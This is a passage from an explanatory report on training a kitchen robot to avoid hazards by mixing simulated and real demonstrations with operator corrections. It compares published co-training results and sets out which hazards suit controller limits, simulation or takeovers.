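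Training the simulated policy further on the corrections worked less well, because the policy tended to lose what it had learned in simulation. The difference was largest when the researchers deliberately widened the reality gap in five ways, such as faulty perception or a weakened controller. Their method then averaged 77%, compared with 18% for IWR, the best competing method.

That forgetting matters to a team that has trained caution in simulation, because a few hundred corrections about gripping could erase what the robot learned from thousands of simulated spills. Leaving the simulated policy unchanged avoids this, but the added correction can still override it. Suppose the simulated policy keeps the arm 30 centimetres from an open laptop, and the operator keeps nudging it 20 centimetres closer because the glass happens to be there. If the gate later applies that correction near a laptop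 with no glass beside it, the arm may pass 10 centimetres from the laptop.

Jiang and colleagues measured only task success. They show examples of what they call safety-aware actions, without counting them.

### Mixing simulated and real data in one training run

In the simplest kind of mixed training, often called co-training, the policy imitates simulated and real demonstrations together:

loss = α × (imitation loss on simulated data) + (1 − α) × (imitation loss on real data)

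The ratio α is the probability that a training example comes from simulation. *HyperSim* (2026) sets it just below 1 because simulated data is much more plentiful than real data.

Four other projects measured how much mixing simulated and real training data helps on real robots. *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested six tasks on an arm and a humanoid, and average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with both. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested a robot on pushing a T-shaped block into place. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used three harder tasks, such as hanging up a mug. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues,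 2026) trained OpenVLA and π0.5 on four table-top tasks.

| Test | Real demonstrations per task | Simulated demonstrations per task | Best simulated share | Success, real data only | Success, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddukuri and colleagues, moving a cup | 20 | 1,000 | 99% | 65% | 95% |
| Lei and colleagues | 50 | About 3,000 | 90% to 98%, by task | 28% | 51% |
| Wei and colleagues | 10 | Up to 2,000 | Depended on the amount of data | 10% | 70% |
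| Wei and colleagues | 50 | Up to 2,000 | Depended on the amount of data | 50% | 95% |
| Shi and colleagues, π0.5 | 20 to 50 | 1,000 | Varied by task | 27% | 46% |

The 51% in the second row comes from picking the best ratio for each task after the trials. Mixed training averaged 39% across all three ratios that Lei and colleagues tried on the real robot.

The ratio of simulated to real data matters most at the extreme. When Maddukuri and colleagues raised the simulated share for the cup from 99% to between 99.5% and 99.9%, success dropped from 95% to as low as 60%. With 1,000 simulated and 20 real demonstrations, training at a 99% share uses each simulated demonstration about twice as often as each real one. At 99.9%, it uses them 20 times as often. A sensible starting point is to try the natural proportion of the two data sets and a few ratios on either side.

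Takeovers need extra weight in a mixture of simulated and real data. If 1% of the training examples are real and a tenth of those come from takeovers, takeovers make up only 1 in 1,000 examples.

Shi and colleagues followed mixed training with trial-and-error practice in simulation, during which the policy kept imitating the real demonstrations so that it wouldn't drift away from them. This raised π0.5's average success from 45.9% to 66.1%. On the pick-and-place task, the full method reached 81.3%, compared with 6.3% for a version without any real data. This is probably the best template for hazard training, because a team could add a damage penalty to the trial-and-error part. The study rewarded only task success, and its simulator had only rigid objects, so it couldn't simulate spilled water.

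Combining simulated and real data has a drawback for safety, because the policy can learn to tell the two apart. Wei and colleagues found that their best policies had learned to do this, and that perfectly realistic simulated images made the robot perform worse. The simulated physics differed from the real physics, so the policy needed to know which applied. Lei and colleagues also found that a small network could distinguish simulated from real scenes almost perfectly using the policy's internal features.

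That helps a robot adjust its pushing, but the robot could learn to be cautious only in simulation. If all the laptops, knives and hot pans are in the simulated data, and the real demonstrations show only tidy worktops, the policy can learn to avoid laptops in rendered images and ignore them in camera images. To prevent this, a team can record real demonstrations in the same kitchen with and without harmless stand-ins for the hazards. None of the four projects tested for this problem, because none measured safety.

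### Dividing the work for the kitchen robot

Suppose an operator supervises the kitchen robot for four weeks at 20 crossings a day, or 560 crossings in total. A problem that comes up once in 20 crossings would lead to about 28 takeovers. A spill that threatens once in 1,000 crossings would have a 57% chance of not coming up at all. If the team needs eight corrections, the most that Bahety and colleagues used per task, the problem has to occur about once in 70 crossings. For rarer dangers, the team has to use simulation or staged trials.

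Protection against some dangers shouldn't depend on learning. The team can instead set a limit in the controller, the software that turns the policy's commands into motor movements, so that it applies whatever the policy proposes. Kim and colleagues say this kind of low-level safe control has rigorous tools for keeping a robot within limits, as long as the model of its motion is good. Such limits suit hazards that the team can express as a number the robot measures for itself.

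| Hazard | Where to handle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing too hard on a hand | Controller limit on force | One failure is too many, and the robot can measure the force |
| Swinging fast near a person | Controller limit on speed, plus simulated people | The limit works even if the policy misjudges the person |
| Touching a hot hob | Simulation with a thermal sensor, plus a no-go zone while the hob reports that it is on | The operator can't see the heat |
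| Spilling on the laptop | Simulation for the route, takeovers for how fast to carry a full glass | The spill is rare, and simulated water is unreliable |
| Knocking over things in clutter | Simulation first, then takeovers | Simulators produce many collisions, but real objects slip differently |
| Dropping a wet towel | Takeovers | It is common, does little harm and is hard to simulate |
| A cupboard door that one resident leaves open | Takeovers | Nobody would have built it into the simulator |

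*SafeLoop* split its training in a similar way, with simulation for the decision rule and real images for part of the risk prediction.

The team should switch on the controller limits during simulated training, so that the policy learns to work within them and doesn't get stuck against them later. After every round of corrections, it should rerun the simulated hazards, including the rare ones, to check that the policy hasn't forgotten them. To estimate what an operator prevented by taking over, the team can replay the moment in a reconstructed copy of the kitchen and let the robot carry on. Individual replays are often inaccurate, so the team should run each one many times with varied friction and timing.

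### Whether real data will replace hazard simulators

Some of the evidence above favours real data. Wei and colleagues' block-pushing robot succeeded in all 20 trials after training on 150 real demonstrations and no simulated data. Adding more simulated data eventually stopped helping, and only more real data improved performance further. Maddukuri and colleagues list liquids and deformable objects among the things that are still hard to simulate accurately, and much of what goes wrong in a kitchen involves them.

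The argument is stronger for fleets. If 1,000 kitchen robots each make 20 crossings a day, they make 7.3 million a year. If a spill threatens once in 1,000 crossings, the fleet would encounter that hazard 7,300 times a year in real kitchens. A company with that much experience might see little reason to maintain a simulation of the same hazard.

But an operator has to watch those crossings to step in before any damage is done. At two minutes each, they take about 243,000 hours a year, or the working time of some 120 people. Without supervision, the company learns about a spill only after it has happened in a customer's home. An accident that occurs once in 10 million crossings would still come up less than once a year, and it might injure a child.

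The block-pushing result may not hold for many other tasks either. Wei and colleagues note that some tasks can still lack enough data after thousands of demonstrations. Maddukuri and colleagues found that simulated data still helped on a set of pick-and-place tasks when they raised the number of real demonstrations to 400.

Real data will probably replace simulated data first in tasks where mistakes are common and do little damage, such as folding, gripping and wiping. Simulation will probably be needed longer for severe accidents, because better robots and quicker operators leave fewer of them to learn from, and only a simulator can repeat one exactly after a software update.
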